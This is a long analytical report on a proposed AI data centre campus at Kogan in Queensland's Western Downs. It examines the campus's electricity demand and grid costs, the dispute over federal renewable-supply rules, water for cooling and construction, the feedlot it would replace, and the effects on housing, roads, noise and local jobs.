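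Generating an average of 47 GWh a day would take nearly 8 GW of solar farms or about 5.5 GW of wind farms at typical rates of output. Zerra has pointed to 5.4 GW of generation and storage in the surrounding region, but that capacity already has customers. A campus supplied by solar alone would also need around 20 GWh of storage to get through ten hours of darkness. A mixture of wind and solar would need less storage, since wind often blows at night.

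The campus could reduce its effect on prices by using less electricity when power is scarce. A company training a model can pause for an hour with little loss. Inference is harder to pause because customers are waiting for answers, although the operator could switch to batteries or send some requests to another site.

Network charges work differently because most of the cost of a transmission line is in building it, and its owner recovers a roughly fixed sum from users each year. In a simplified example, a network costs A$1 billion a year and its users take 60 terawatt-hours, so they pay A$16.70 per megawatt-hour. If a new campus takes another 17 terawatt-hours and pays the same rate as everyone else, the charge falls to A$13. But if the campus requires new lines that cost A$400 million a year, and all users share that cost, the charge rises to A$18.20. The effect on other users therefore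 depends on how much new equipment the campus requires and who pays for it, although real network charges also depend on location and peak demand.

Kogan has the advantage of being close to the Braemar substation, so the connection would be short. It is less clear whether the lines beyond Braemar could carry another 2 GW, which is a question for Powerlink. *Powering the Digital Economy*, from the renewable energy industry's association, the Clean Energy Council, lists better use of the network among the opportunities that data centres bring. This would benefit other customers if the network has room.

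Some analysts think data centres get too much of the blame. The Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, argues that Australia is building electricity infrastructure too slowly and would be even if the data centres went elsewhere, because electric vehicles, population growth and the switch from gas to electricity also add to demand. This is a good reason to speed up construction but only weak support for the campus. A customer that uses the equivalent of a fifth or more of the state's current consumption makes the shortage worse unless it brings its own supply.

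### What Zerra and Anthropic have offered

The switching stations and substation in Zerra's plans would let the campus take power from the grid. The plans do not describe the batteries as storage for the wider grid, and none of this equipment would generate electricity for everyday use.

w.media reports that the application describes a phased power strategy, which would combine electricity from nearby generation with capacity on the transmission network. The large power stations nearby burn gas, although there are also solar farms. A contract with an existing station would secure power for the campus but add nothing to the state's supply, so the current users of that station's output would have to get their electricity elsewhere.

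Anthropic's known commitment is its memorandum with the federal government, which does not commit the company to a particular power project at Kogan. Neither Anthropic nor Zerra appears to have named a wind farm, solar farm or large battery that it will build or pay for, or promised to compensate Queenslanders for higher bills. The companies may have good reason to wait, since Zerra has not yet settled its supply with Powerlink and the state. But by early December, no one had publicly answered the question Balmain asked in September.

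### The federal plan and Queensland's refusal

The federal government wants to require new data centres to add at least as much generation to the grid as they consume, according to *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules* (Stan, 2026). Under this principle, which officials call "causer pays", a company that creates new demand would fund the generation to meet it, so that it does not compete with households for existing electricity.

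Queensland opposed the plan from early on. According to National Account, it was the only state or territory outside an earlier agreement between energy ministers. At a virtual meeting on 28 July 2026, the Northern Territory joined Queensland in opposing most of the measures, including a national rulebook. The plan needed the consent of every state and territory, so either could have blocked it.

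In response, the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, had indicated by 25 August that the federal government would legislate whether or not the states agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules*). That day, the day before he was to meet the prime minister and the other state leaders, Crisafulli vowed to fight any requirement to use renewable electricity. The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026) adds that he was launching his own bid to attract more investment.

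Crisafulli's alternative, which he calls technology-agnostic, would count coal and gas alongside renewables. A practical argument for it is that a data centre needs power all night, and coal and gas plants can provide it without storage. A strict renewables rule might also send investors to another country, where their data centres might run on coal anyway.

The main counterargument is about cost. Edis (2026), in *The Queensland LNP plan for coal-powered data centres*, warns that everyone's power prices will rise unless data centres pay for new renewables and storage to cover their demand. He says new coal power could cost taxpayers A$20 billion "a pop". Alexander Hoysted, co-founder of the Carbon Zero Initiative, told The Queenslander that a renewables requirement could remove the risk to prices.

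The effect on bills, though, depends mostly on whether the supply is new. A gas plant that Zerra paid for would also protect households from a shortage, but less well than wind and solar, because gas is expensive and often sets the market price. An old coal station that switched its sales to the campus would not protect them at all. Emissions depend on the type of generation. Queensland's approach could therefore meet part of the objection about bills if it counted only new power stations, but it would do little to address concerns about pollution.

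The federal government's constitutional power to impose national rules is also in dispute. Dan Tehan, the federal opposition's energy spokesman, asked how Bowen intended to impose them, and suggested that he might rely on the corporations power, which lets the federal parliament make laws about companies. Australian governments have traditionally regulated energy together, and Stanciuc expects that a federal law directly regulating state energy markets would be tested in court. Howland reports in *Bowen takes on Liberal states over data centre rules* that Bowen told the National Press Club the federal government would override states that opposed the rules.

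### Where the rules stand

After the leaders met in late August, the two governments gave different impressions of the result. According to Berkman, the premier said Queensland would opt out, but Bowen denied there would be any "carve-outs". In ESD News' *Bowen insists no ‘carve-outs’ in data centre legislation*, he promised binding standards "across the country without exception", with 100% renewables backed by firming (storage or other plants that supply power when wind and sun are low). But he said the owners of state-owned fossil fuel plants could argue, case by case, for permission to supply data centres with coal or gas power.

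That exception closely fits the circumstances at Kogan. The power stations closest to the site burn gas, but the coal-fired Kogan Creek Power Station, elsewhere in the district, belongs to CS Energy, which the Queensland government owns. At about 750 megawatts, it could supply more than the first building needs, but less than half of what the finished campus would need. If the federal government approved such an arrangement, the campus could open without new renewable supply and cause much of the pollution that objectors fear. The Climate Council's *Confirmation on renewable-powered data centres welcome, but risks remain* says the exception "adds uncertainty and risk for communities".

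The draft standards cover facilities with loads of 30 megawatts or more, and states may add stricter requirements but not weaker ones, according to PV Tech's *States will be free to add more rigorous requirements*. Each of Zerra's four buildings would have a load 12 times that threshold. Sam Markham, a policy manager at the battery company Fluence, warned in the same article that a data centre could technically pass a renewables test by buying certificates from existing solar farms, without adding any capacity to the grid. The Clean Energy Council has proposed a framework that includes both certificates and additional renewable supply with firming.

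The law would also have to address timing. Anthropic hopes to use the first building in 2027, and a large wind farm usually takes several years to plan and build. Unless Zerra can buy into projects already under construction, the first building would depend on existing power stations for some time, even if the company eventually matched all of its demand.

As of mid-November, the federal government was still considering the regulations. The Queenslander reported that the government was expected to publish draft legislation before the end of the year, which parliament would then have to pass. For now, no federal law obliges Zerra to add electricity to the grid. The Climate Council and the Carbon Zero Initiative want the rules to apply to every data centre above 30 megawatts that starts operating after March 2026, which would include the Western Downs Digital Park regardless of when the council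 approved it. If parliament instead exempted projects that already had planning permission, Zerra would have a strong reason to want a quick decision from the council, and the people asking for a pause would have a better argument.

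## Water: cooling, construction and drought

Liza Balmain also asked in September where the campus's water would come from, and got no answer. An El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often brings dry winters and springs to eastern Australia, was setting in at the time, according to AAP. In October the district had its first rain in months, Whiteman reported. The state later gave water security as one of its reasons for the freeze.

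Zerra responds that the campus would need very little water because fans would cool it. The published figures support this for the finished buildings, but they are less reassuring about the years of construction and do not cover Dalby's growth.

### How cooling uses water

In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building trickles through a tower where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away, and the operator has to replace the water lost. Each litre absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat as it turns to vapour, so removing 1.44 GW of heat this way would evaporate about 600 litres a second. That is about 52 megalitres (million litres) a day, or 19 gigalitres (billion litres) a year.

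In practice, data centres use less, because they seldom run at full load and can often shed heat without evaporating water. *Goodman Lodges Mars Road Lane Cove West Data Centre Development Application* (In the Cove) describes a proposed 90-megawatt centre in Sydney that would use 510 megalitres of drinking water a year for cooling. Sixteen such centres would match the capacity planned at Kogan and use about 8.2 gigalitres a year. All of Australia's existing data centres use 5.5 gigalitres of drinking water a year, according to AirTrunk's *Data Centres as Enabling Infrastructure* (2025). However, water use depends heavily on weather and design. Microsoft (2025) also cools its Australian data centres by evaporation, but says the method needs water less than 5% of the year.

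Air cooling works like a car radiator. Liquid absorbs heat inside the building and flows through outdoor coils, where fans blow air across them, before returning inside. The liquid stays in the pipes, so the operator only has to replace what is lost through leaks and maintenance. "Air-cooled" at Kogan describes how heat leaves the site, so the chips themselves may still be cooled by large volumes of liquid circulating inside. Arup's *Data Centre Futures* explains that blowing air over servers works less well as computing gets denser, which pushes developers towards liquid cooling.

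Air cooling takes more electricity, as AirTrunk also notes, because a dry radiator, unlike evaporation, can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air. On a hot afternoon an air-cooled centre may have to run compressors like those in a refrigerator. If this added a tenth to the computers' load at Kogan, the campus would draw another 144 megawatts, enough for about 180,000 homes. In return, Zerra would save several gigalitres of water a year. This is a sensible trade on a site 600 metres from a major substation and 15 km from the nearest water main, but it makes the campus somewhat harder to supply with power.

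Zerra's public statements leave some doubt about whether it would use evaporative cooling. The company promises "100 per cent air-cooled technology" on its website, Craze reports, while w.media describes the approach in the application as "primarily" air-cooled. Some operators of air-cooled plants spray water on the coils during heatwaves. If evaporation removed 1% of the campus's heat over a year, it would use about 190 megalitres of water, several times the amount in the application.

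### What the finished campus would use

Craze reports that the completed campus will use about 16,500 litres of water a day. But w.media and Real Estate Source both give that figure for one completed building, which makes the total for all four about 66,000 litres a day.

Judging by the staff numbers, the higher total is probably right. The economic assessment forecasts about 1,400 workers on the site. If they shared 16.5 kilolitres a day, each would have 12 litres, barely enough for the toilets. The figure is more plausible for one building with 350 workers. According to w.media, each building would need 10.6 kilolitres of drinking-quality water a day and 5.9 kilolitres of lower quality. That is 30 litres of drinking-quality water per worker, about what people use in an ordinary office. Most of the water in the application is therefore probably for people, with very little for cooling.

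At 16.5 kilolitres a day, each building would use 6 megalitres a year. W.media gives 4.8 megalitres, perhaps because 16.5 kilolitres is the figure for a busy day. At the higher rate, the four buildings would use 24 megalitres a year. The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world’s largest data centres?* equates 40 megalitres a day with the use of 80,000 households, so the campus would use about as much as 130 households. If Zerra cooled the campus the way Goodman proposes to cool the Sydney centre, the campus would use around 340 times as much water.

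The table compares this with the other water uses that the project would create or replace. The sections below explain the estimates for the feedlot and the newcomers.

| Use | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four finished buildings | 66 kilolitres | 24 megalitres |
| Construction, if it stayed at its peak | 522 kilolitres | 190 megalitres |
| Filling the cooling loops of four buildings | – | 108 megalitres, once |
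| 1,750 newcomers to the district | 440 kilolitres | 160 megalitres |
| The feedlot's present 16,000 cattle | 840 kilolitres | 310 megalitres |
| Four buildings cooled like the Sydney proposal | 22,400 kilolitres | 8,200 megalitres |

Fears about the cooling are understandable, because much of the public discussion concerns evaporative cooling in cities. The Conversation reports a forecast by Sydney Water that data centres could account for 25% of the city's water demand by 2035. Even the Sydney forecasts are uncertain, because utilities base their high-growth scenarios on applications for connections, many of which may never go ahead, according to Pursuit's *What AI data centres really mean for Australia’s water supply*. These figures are of little use to a farmer near Dalby who wants to know how much water a campus cooled by fans would need.

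### The cattle already drink more

The campus would replace a feedlot, whose cattle drink a lot of water. The best account of the feedlot's water supply seems to come from its owner. The Department of State Development, Infrastructure and Planning's *Objection to Assessment Application for a Regional Interests Development Approval* (2025) contains emails in which a feedlot owner objected to a pipeline connection planned by Arrow Energy. The department blacked out the owner's name, but the feedlot is beside the Braemar power stations and had a capacity of 15,400 standard cattle units (one 600-kilogram animal each), with plans to expand to 24,000. Beef Central's *Top 25 Lotfeeders* (2023) gives the same two numbers for Wambo Feedlot at Kogan, so the emails almost certainly describe this site.

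According to the emails, 200 megalitres a year is enough drinking water for just over 8,000 cattle units, or about 25 kilolitres per unit. The 16,000 cattle that Whiteman saw in October would equal roughly 12,300 units, at the ratio of cattle to units in Beef Central's profile. They would drink about 310 megalitres a year, nearly 13 times what the finished campus would use. Even at its peak, construction would use water at well below this rate.

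This is a strong point in the project's favour, although removing the feedlot would not necessarily save water for the district. The owners might send their cattle to another feedlot nearby, where the cattle would drink just as much. Feedlot operators on the Darling Downs are already worried about their water supply. Beef Central's *Does the Darling Downs have enough water to keep building feedlots* (2026) describes an industry conference in Dalby where this was a key theme.

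The feedlot's water supply is also less secure than its volume suggests. Since 2004 much of the water has come from Arrow's gas wells. A 2010 deed provided for between 200 and 547.5 megalitres a year, which the owner stored with rainwater runoff in a 340-megalitre dam. By June 2025 the owner and Arrow were in dispute over this supply, as the owner wanted treated water and Arrow refused to provide it. Beef Central reported that Wambo had also gone to the Federal Court at some point to make a gas company supply it with water from the company's wells.

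Max Winders, one of the owners of the Wambo feedlot, wrote in a 2023 comment published by Beef Central that the water level in its bores had also fallen, by 50 metres since gas extraction began. He blamed gas wells that connected a shallower aquifer to the deeper one he relied on. Winders was in dispute with the industry, and this is his account. He is also the landowner who consented to Zerra's application, and his complaint about losing groundwater to gas companies is much the same as that of Balmain's group.

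### Rain, recycling and the dam

According to Craze, Zerra would prefer to supply the finished campus with rainwater, supplemented by on-site recycling and an existing dam, presumably the feedlot's. This partly answers Balmain's question, but it differs from what the feedlot owner told the state in 2025. The owner wrote that the special industrial area around the site could get water only from the ground or from whatever was left over from an existing pipeline. The owner was arguing for a share of Arrow's water and had reason to stress scarcity, but the contrast shows how much the plan depends on catching enough rain.

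A rough calculation suggests that the roofs could collect enough water. The first building would have a floor area of 36,000 square metres. If it has a single storey, its roof is about the same size, and Dalby's average rainfall of roughly 600 millimetres would drop 21.6 megalitres on it each year. Collecting four-fifths of that would yield 17 megalitres, nearly three times the 6 megalitres the building needs. In a severe drought with a third of the usual rain, the yield would fall to 5.8 megalitres, just under the building's needs. A two-storey building with half as much roof would fall well short in such a year. To get through six months without rain, each building would need to store 3 megalitres, which would take a large set of tanks but only a small part of a 340-megalitre dam.

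Recycling would help in a drought because wastewater keeps flowing. Infrastructure Australia's *Secure, Sustainable Water for Growth* recommends recycled water for industrial uses partly for this reason. At Kogan, the wastewater would come mainly from staff. Treating a little over half of the 10.6 kilolitres they would use in each building would provide the 5.9 kilolitres of lower-quality water.

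The dam is harder to rely on. Runoff into it would fail in the same dry years as the roof supply, and an open dam in this climate loses more than a metre of depth a year to evaporation. Gas-field water does not depend on rain, but Zerra would need to make a new agreement with Arrow or take over the disputed one. Arrow also plans to supply farmers. Arrow Energy's *Construction of Arrow’s beneficial water network commences* (2025) announced a 146-kilometre network to return up to 7,000 megalitres of treated water a year to them in exchange for leaving groundwater in the ground. The finished campus would need only a third of 1% of that volume.

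If all these sources failed, the campus could run on two or three tanker loads a day. A town might refuse to sell it water in a drought, but the campus would need so little water that a shortage would threaten Zerra more than its neighbours.

### Construction comes before the roofs

W.media reports that construction would need about 322 kilolitres of water a day at its peak, plus up to 200 for dust control and other site work. The total matches the 522 kilolitres that Craze gives and is nearly eight times the daily use of the finished campus. Water use would be below the peak on most days of construction.

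The peak of 322 kilolitres a day may or may not include the village for 1,500 construction workers. It equals 215 litres per worker, close to what people use at home, so the village may account for most of it. If the engineers counted the village separately, the true peak would be more than 800 kilolitres a day.

Each building would also need 26.9 megalitres to flush and fill its cooling loops before it opened, as much water as it would normally use in four and a half years. Four buildings would need 108 megalitres, and the two further buildings in HDR's design would bring the total to 161. This water would be needed only once unless the operator later had to drain and refill the loops.

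Rainwater can't supply much of this water in the first stage because the roof that would collect it hasn't been built. Even after the roof is finished, the first building would need about 19 months of average rain to fill its cooling loops. Anthropic hopes to move in during 2027, so the builders would need most of the water within the next year or so, possibly while the El Niño is still reducing rainfall. Dust control also takes more water when the ground is dry.

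The dam could supply much of the water needed for construction if it were full. Otherwise the builders would have to buy treated gas-field water, pump from bores or truck water in. Trucking in enough to meet peak demand would take 17 or 18 tankers a day, each carrying 30 kilolitres. Press accounts of the application name rainwater, recycling and the dam as sources for the operating campus but no source for construction, so Balmain's complaint still stands on this point.

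### Dalby's supply and a larger town

Balmain also worried about water for a growing town, and the arithmetic supports her. If newcomers filled half of the 1,400 permanent jobs and each belonged to a household of two or three people, the district would gain about 1,750 residents. At 250 litres a day each, they would use 160 megalitres a year, more than six times as much as the campus. The number would be lower if more jobs went to locals or if workers commuted from elsewhere, but even 300 new residents would use more water than all four buildings.

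These people would depend on town water. A council representative told Business View Oceania (2024) that Dalby gets most of its supply from bores and the rest from the river. The original bores drew on shallow, easily treated groundwater. Deeper water is harder and more expensive to treat, so each addition tends to cost more than the last.

The Queensland government gave the council A$4.17 million for Dalby's water infrastructure earlier in 2026. Smith, the mayor, told Craze that the money supported long-term water security and flood resilience. The sum is small compared with the A$14.5 billion construction project. Craze does not connect the money to the campus or report how much new water it would provide.

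Western Downs Regional Council's *New Bulk Water Source* reports that the district has no unallocated surface water and that groundwater is limited and expensive to reach. Licence holders are entitled to 400,000 megalitres a year, but the actual yield is below 244,000. Some smaller towns can't take more residents without a new source. The council expects industrial demand to rise by 110% and town demand by 20% over 30 years. Its brochure *Build Nathan Dam* adds that communities have exhausted their groundwater leases and opportunities for reuse.

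The council published these figures to persuade other governments to pay for a dam, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the mayor's enthusiasm for the campus. The council expects the district's population to grow by about 2,450 people, or 7%, over two decades. On the assumptions above, the campus could bring 70% of that growth within a few years.

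The finished campus would use about a ten-thousandth of the district water yield that the council reports, and construction at its peak would use less than a thousandth. A claim that the finished campus would drain the region is therefore wrong unless Zerra changes the cooling. The problem is more local, because the district's total yield does not help a town whose bores are already at their limit.

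### Water at the power stations

The campus would also use water indirectly, through the power stations that supplied it. A coal station with evaporative cooling towers uses roughly 2 megalitres for every gigawatt-hour it generates. If such stations supplied a quarter of the campus's maximum annual consumption of 17.2 terawatt-hours, they would use about 8.6 gigalitres a year, slightly more than the campus itself would need for evaporative cooling. In that case, air cooling the campus would move the water use to the power stations instead of avoiding it.

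The effect on the Western Downs depends on the power station. Kogan Creek uses air cooling and needs about a tenth as much water as a conventional coal station. The Braemar gas stations take water from the gas field and purify it themselves, according to the feedlot owner's emails. The coal stations with large evaporative towers are in other districts and draw on other rivers and dams, so their extra use would not empty a bore near Cecil Plains. Wind and solar farms use almost no water, so requiring new renewable supply would address most of this problem as well as the emissions.

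### Turning a low estimate into a limit

Councillors in Toowoomba, the next large council area to the east, voted unanimously on 18 August 2026 to have staff draft a policy that would stop new data centres from using drinking water in their operations. The vote came two days after the Western Downs council received Zerra's application, and the draft is due by February 2027. W.Media's *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount* (2026) reports that Toowoomba's council was receiving about two enquiries a week from data centre developers, drawn by its industrial land.

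Rebecca Vonhoff, the deputy mayor, told W.Media that without a policy the council was not in a "legally defensible position" to require recycled water. She did not want to ban data centres, and the motion explicitly excludes energy and jobs. She also said that an existing centre at Wellcamp, near Toowoomba, already uses a closed loop.

The policy would not apply at Kogan, which is in another council's area and has no connection to Toowoomba's network. It would change little there anyway, because Zerra already plans to avoid town water. It is relevant because Vonhoff argues that a council should set the requirement before a developer needs the water. Sydney is an example of what can happen when the requirement is not set early. Ten approved data centres there projected a combined use of 9.6 gigalitres a year, according to Reuters (2025). Only five had outlined how they would reduce it, and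 the state planning department did not comment on whether those plans were measurable.

The Western Downs council could make approval conditional on a cap of 24 megalitres a year for the finished campus. If Zerra's estimate is right, the cap wouldn't restrict its planned water use, but it would rule out any significant use of evaporative cooling. It would also settle the difference between "primarily" and "100 per cent". The council could also require Zerra to name a source for construction water before work starts, and forbid it to use new bores or Dalby's supply. With those conditions, farmers would have little reason to fear the campus's own use of water, even in a drought like the one in 2019.

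A cap on the campus's water use would not limit demand from new residents in Dalby, because the council, not Zerra, would supply them. The council could charge housing developers for pipes and treatment, but it would still have to find the extra water.

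## Farmland, housing, roads, noise and jobs

Objectors also wrote to the council about noise, road damage and pressure on housing, which would mostly affect people near Kogan and in the towns that serve it. The mayor, Andrew Smith, weighs the jobs against these concerns. But the jobs would themselves add to demand for housing and roads, because every worker who moves to the district needs a home and a way of getting to the site. If fewer jobs come than forecast, the housing and traffic problems will be smaller too.

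### The land and the feedlot

Press reports describe the land differently. Craze writes that "thousands of hectares of grazing land" would switch from grain production to data processing, and EconoTimes calls the site former farmland. But the site covers only 725.5 hectares, and it is still a working feedlot, where cattle live in pens and eat feed that mostly comes from elsewhere. In October, Whiteman saw cattle there standing under shade sails while a truck delivered grain to their troughs.

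Whiteman's figure of 16,000 is the number of cattle on one day. The 24,000 in most reports matches the capacity the owner planned to expand to, so it was probably never the size of the herd.

The site has room for both the feedlot and the data centre, and the feedlot could keep running while Zerra built the first stage. At a typical 15 square metres per animal, pens for 24,000 cattle would cover 36 hectares, or 5% of the site. The data centre buildings would have about 19.5 hectares of floor space, according to w.media. However, Craze reports that the campus would eventually replace the feedlot, and cattle dust would be a nuisance in buildings cooled with outside air.

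The site appears to have little protection as farmland. It is in a special industry area, and press accounts of the application do not mention any protected cropping land there. Queensland's law restricting mining and gas projects on its best farmland does not apply to data centres. Albanese has promised national rules to keep data centres off prime farmland. These might affect Kogan if they defined prime farmland by soil rather than zoning, but a feedlot on industrial land would be an unusual place to apply them.

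No one is forcing a farmer off this land. The Wambo Cattle Company agreed to Zerra's application and presumably expects to profit from it. By contrast, Queensland farmers generally can't veto gas wells on their properties, which is one reason the gas dispute became so bitter.

Losing the feedlot would matter more to its suppliers and staff. At around 9 kilograms of grain per animal per day, 16,000 cattle eat about 50,000 tonnes a year, and local growers could be supplying much of it. Those growers would have other customers. The *Western Downs Development Status Report 2022*, from the regional business group TSBE, counted 47 feedlot operators in the region. One of them has applied to expand to 65,250 standard cattle units, according to PlanningAlerts' *1348 Goombi-Fairymeadow Road Greenswamp QLD*, which would make it far larger than Wambo's feedlot.

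Katie-Anne Mulder, who runs the Queensland Renewable Energy Council, told Oladimeji that coal and gas had long sat "alongside grain, cotton, feedlots and other agricultural production" in the Western Downs. That fairly describes Kogan, where power stations surround the feedlot. Farmers have more reason to worry about the development the campus might attract than about the campus itself. PlanningAlerts' *1933 Dalby-Kogan Road Kogan QLD* lists a separate application, received by the local council this year, for "major electricity infrastructure" at the same address. The wind and solar farms needed to match the campus's demand would also take up far more land than the campus.

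### Where the builders would live

The economic assessment by Urbis estimates 1,500 direct construction jobs, and Zerra plans a temporary village with enough room for that many workers. But Smith told AAP that construction alone could create more than 2,000 jobs. He might have been counting some of the 2,120 indirect jobs that Urbis expects at suppliers and other businesses, or have heard a higher estimate of the workforce.

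The figure of 1,500 workers may be low. Spending A$14.5 billion over five years with that many workers comes to A$1.9 million per worker per year, which is a lot even though much of the money would go on equipment made elsewhere. Meta expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak when it announced a campus of somewhat larger capacity in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in 2024. Anthropic also hopes to move in during 2027, which would push Zerra to hire more people at once.

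A few hundred extra workers can overwhelm a small town's rental market. Suppose a town has 1,500 rented homes and 2% are vacant, so 30 are available. If 500 workers can't get a place in the workers' village and share houses in groups of four, they need 125 houses. Their employers often pay the rent, and four workers on construction wages can outbid one family. Landlords raise the rent when a lease ends, and the tenants who lose out tend to be people whose income doesn't depend on the project, such as shop workers and pensioners. Rents in Chinchilla and other gas towns in the district climbed steeply during the construction boom early in the last decade and collapsed when the builders left, which hurt people who had bought houses near the peak.

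The village would prevent most of this if Zerra made it big enough and opened it before the main workforce arrived, but the workers who build it will need beds in town. The district has some spare accommodation of the right kind. A court judgment published on Queensland Judgments describes Stayover Chinchilla, an operating workers' village with approval for 1,000 rooms, though other projects' workers may already fill many of them.

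Other projects will also compete for the same rooms and workers. TSBE's 2024 status report listed more than A$7.5 billion of major projects in the region's pipeline, according to Western Downs Regional Council's *Communities Partnering Framework*. The Digital Park's construction cost is nearly twice that total.

The framework sets out what the council expects of large companies, but it is not law. In July 2025 the council added criteria for housing workers when a project is near a town with a rental vacancy rate below 2%. Queensland law does require developers of large wind and solar farms to assess their projects' social impact, including on housing, and to sign a community benefit agreement with the council before applying for permission. Zerra did not have to do either for its campus, although the developer of a much smaller solar farm built to supply it would.

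The village would not house permanent staff. If half of the forecast 1,400 permanent jobs went to newcomers, the district would need about 700 more homes. Builders would have to put these up while competing with the campus for carpenters and electricians.

### Trucks and commuters

w.media reports the traffic forecasts in the application. In them, a "movement" is a one-way trip, so a truck that makes a delivery and leaves counts twice.

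| Vehicle movements per day | Cars and other light vehicles | Buses | Heavy vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of construction | 200 | – | 230 | 430 |
| Finished campus | 86 | 4 | 30 | 120 |

If all 230 heavy vehicle movements used the same stretch of the Dalby-Kogan Road over a twelve-hour day, a truck would pass about every three minutes. Some would carry oversized loads such as transformers, cranes and prefabricated parts. Objectors are right to single out trucks for road damage, because wear rises with about the fourth power of axle weight. An axle carrying eight tonnes does roughly 10,000 times as much damage as one carrying 800 kilograms.

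The transport assessment suggests that trains could bring some bulk materials or machinery to a private siding in Dalby. This would take trucks off the highways to the east, but they would still have to drive the last 35 km or so to the site. The concrete plant on the site would replace many mixer trucks, but trucks would still have to bring the gravel and cement. The council could make Zerra pay for road repairs as a condition of approval, as is common for large projects. This would deal with most of the complaint about damage, but it would not make the road more pleasant to drive on.

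The forecast for car traffic during construction will hold only if nearly all the workers live in the village. It allows for about 100 light vehicles arriving and leaving each day, while the workforce will be at least 1,500. If 500 workers lived in towns and each drove alone, they would add 1,000 vehicle movements a day. Buses could avoid that, but w.media's summary of the construction traffic does not include any.

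The traffic forecast for the finished campus is much harder to reconcile with the job figures. Each day 43 cars and two buses would arrive, bringing about 140 to 190 workers if each bus carried 50 people and each car one or two. Data centres run around the clock, and on a common roster of twelve-hour shifts about half the staff work on any given day, so this traffic would fit a total workforce of 300 to 400. With 1,400 staff, about 700 would travel to work each day. If 100 of them took the buses and the other 600 drove alone, there would be 1,200 car movements to and from the site, ten times the total in the forecast.

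Unless the traffic forecast covers only part of the campus, either that forecast must therefore be far too low or the economic assessment's jobs forecast must be far too high.

### Fans, generators and building work

Air cooling saves water but makes more noise, because large fans have to push a lot of air past the coils. Press accounts of the application don't give a predicted noise level or the distance to the nearest house, so readers can't properly judge the noise objection from them.

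AirTrunk's proposed 1.2 GW campus at Kemps Creek in western Sydney would have 728 cooling units and 846 diesel generators, according to Information Age's *Concern over Australia’s most power hungry data centre*. It would use 22.4 megalitres of water a year, close to the 24 megalitres expected at Kogan, which suggests a similar reliance on air cooling. With the same amount of equipment per gigawatt, the Western Downs campus would have about 870 cooling units and 1,000 generators.

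The noise would depend heavily on distance, as a rough calculation shows. If each cooling unit has a sound power of 95 decibels, which is plausible for a large, fairly quiet model, 870 of them running together would be about 29 decibels louder than that. Sound from a single source drops by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so over open ground the units would produce about 56 decibels at 1 km, 50 at 2 km and 44 at 4 km. Air, terrain and barriers would reduce these levels, perhaps by 10 decibels at the longest distance, and levels indoors would be a few decibels lower still, even with a window open.

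Queensland's noise policy aims for no more than 30 decibels inside a home at night. Noise from the data centre could exceed that in a house 2 km away, but probably not in one 4 km away. Different fans or a good barrier could change the noise level by 10 decibels either way.

Kogan has advantages over a suburban site, including its industrial zoning. If the site were square, each side would be 2.7 km long, and buildings in the middle would have about a kilometre of Zerra's land around them. Gas-fired power stations already make noise nearby. But a few isolated farmhouses may be within earshot, and country residents are used to quiet nights. Construction workers might sleep closest to the fans, since the first building could be running while their village was still full.

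Generators are loud but rarely run. They would all start at once in a blackout, and operators also test them regularly. Testing 1,000 generators one at a time, for half an hour each per month, would take 500 hours, about three times the working hours in a month. Zerra would therefore have to test several together, and neighbours could hear them on many weekdays.

Construction noise would last four to six years. People near the site would hear earthmoving and the concrete plant, but more people would probably hear the trucks, which have to pass houses along the road. Limits on night deliveries would help the people in those houses more than anything Zerra did at the campus.

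The council can set a noise limit at the nearest homes and require measurements once the first building is running, before Zerra builds the other three. Supporters of the campus also have reason to want this, because quiet fans are much cheaper to order at the start than to install later.

### Where the permanent jobs figure comes from

Smith told AAP in September that the council had been told to expect at least 1,000 permanent jobs once the campus was finished. "That's massive, for our region," he said. AAP's own summary of the deal gave a lower figure, "up to 1000 jobs".

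These numbers probably come from the Urbis assessment, which Zerra's side commissioned to accompany the application. It predicts about 1,400 direct jobs on the site and another 2,100 elsewhere once the campus is running. The project team gave Urbis its assumption about the length of construction and may have supplied the staffing figures as well. The number of on-site jobs is close to one for each of the campus's 1,440 megawatts, so somebody may have applied a ratio, though this is a guess.

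One job per megawatt would be very high. Meta expected about 500 permanent jobs at its Louisiana campus, planned at more than 2 GW. The same ratio at Kogan would give about 360 jobs, which happens to match the traffic forecast. InDaily's *‘Fear developing in a vacuum’* (2026) reported that several multibillion-dollar AI sites in South Australia were expected to generate "hundreds of jobs". These forecasts also come from people who want approval and have no reason to understate the number of jobs.

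A data centre needs few staff because the computers do the work and customers use them remotely. The staff are mainly security guards, electricians, cooling engineers and technicians who replace broken parts. AI chips fail more often than ordinary servers, which could mean a larger workforce here. If each chip and its share of the server drew 2 kilowatts, the campus would hold 720,000 chips. If 5% of them needed attention each year, technicians would handle about 100 a day. That would take dozens of people, or perhaps a hundred across all shifts, which is far fewer than a thousand.

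The application's water figures fit 1,400 workers, but the engineers may have based them on that headcount. Contractors who replace whole generations of chips every few years could also raise the average. The council could ask Zerra for a list of the jobs by role and shift, which would settle the question.

The first building is the only one with a tenant so far. It would have 350 jobs by the Urbis figures, or about 90 at Meta's ratio. The remaining jobs depend on Zerra finding a tenant for the other three buildings.

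Even 360 new jobs would support Smith's case. In a district of 35,000 people, with perhaps 17,000 jobs, that would be a 2% increase, and many of the new jobs would be skilled and well paid. The feedlot's staff, probably a few dozen people, would lose their jobs or move. The gain would be useful, but only the 1,400 figure would really justify the word "massive".

The campus is forecast to add A$760 million a year to Queensland's economy. That figure is gross value added, which includes profits as well as wages, and it covers the whole state. If 1,400 workers earned A$120,000 each, their pay would total A$168 million, less than a quarter of the forecast. Much of the profit would go to Zerra and its investors in Singapore, Sydney and elsewhere.

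### Training, local hiring and community money

In a joint statement that AAP quoted in December, Zerra and Anthropic promised "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". The reported parts of the statement don't include a number of apprenticeships, a share of jobs for local people or a training partner. Dalby electricians and mechanics who have worked in gas and power stations could probably move into data centre work with little retraining. School leavers would need a course to enrol in well before the first building opened.

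Neither company appears to have announced a community fund, although much smaller energy projects nearby have one. Western Downs Green Power Hub's *Local Benefits* describes a grants programme that the solar farm ran in 2023 for Dalby, Chinchilla, Kogan, Tara, Miles and the surrounding areas. Zerra is still consulting the public, so an offer may still come.

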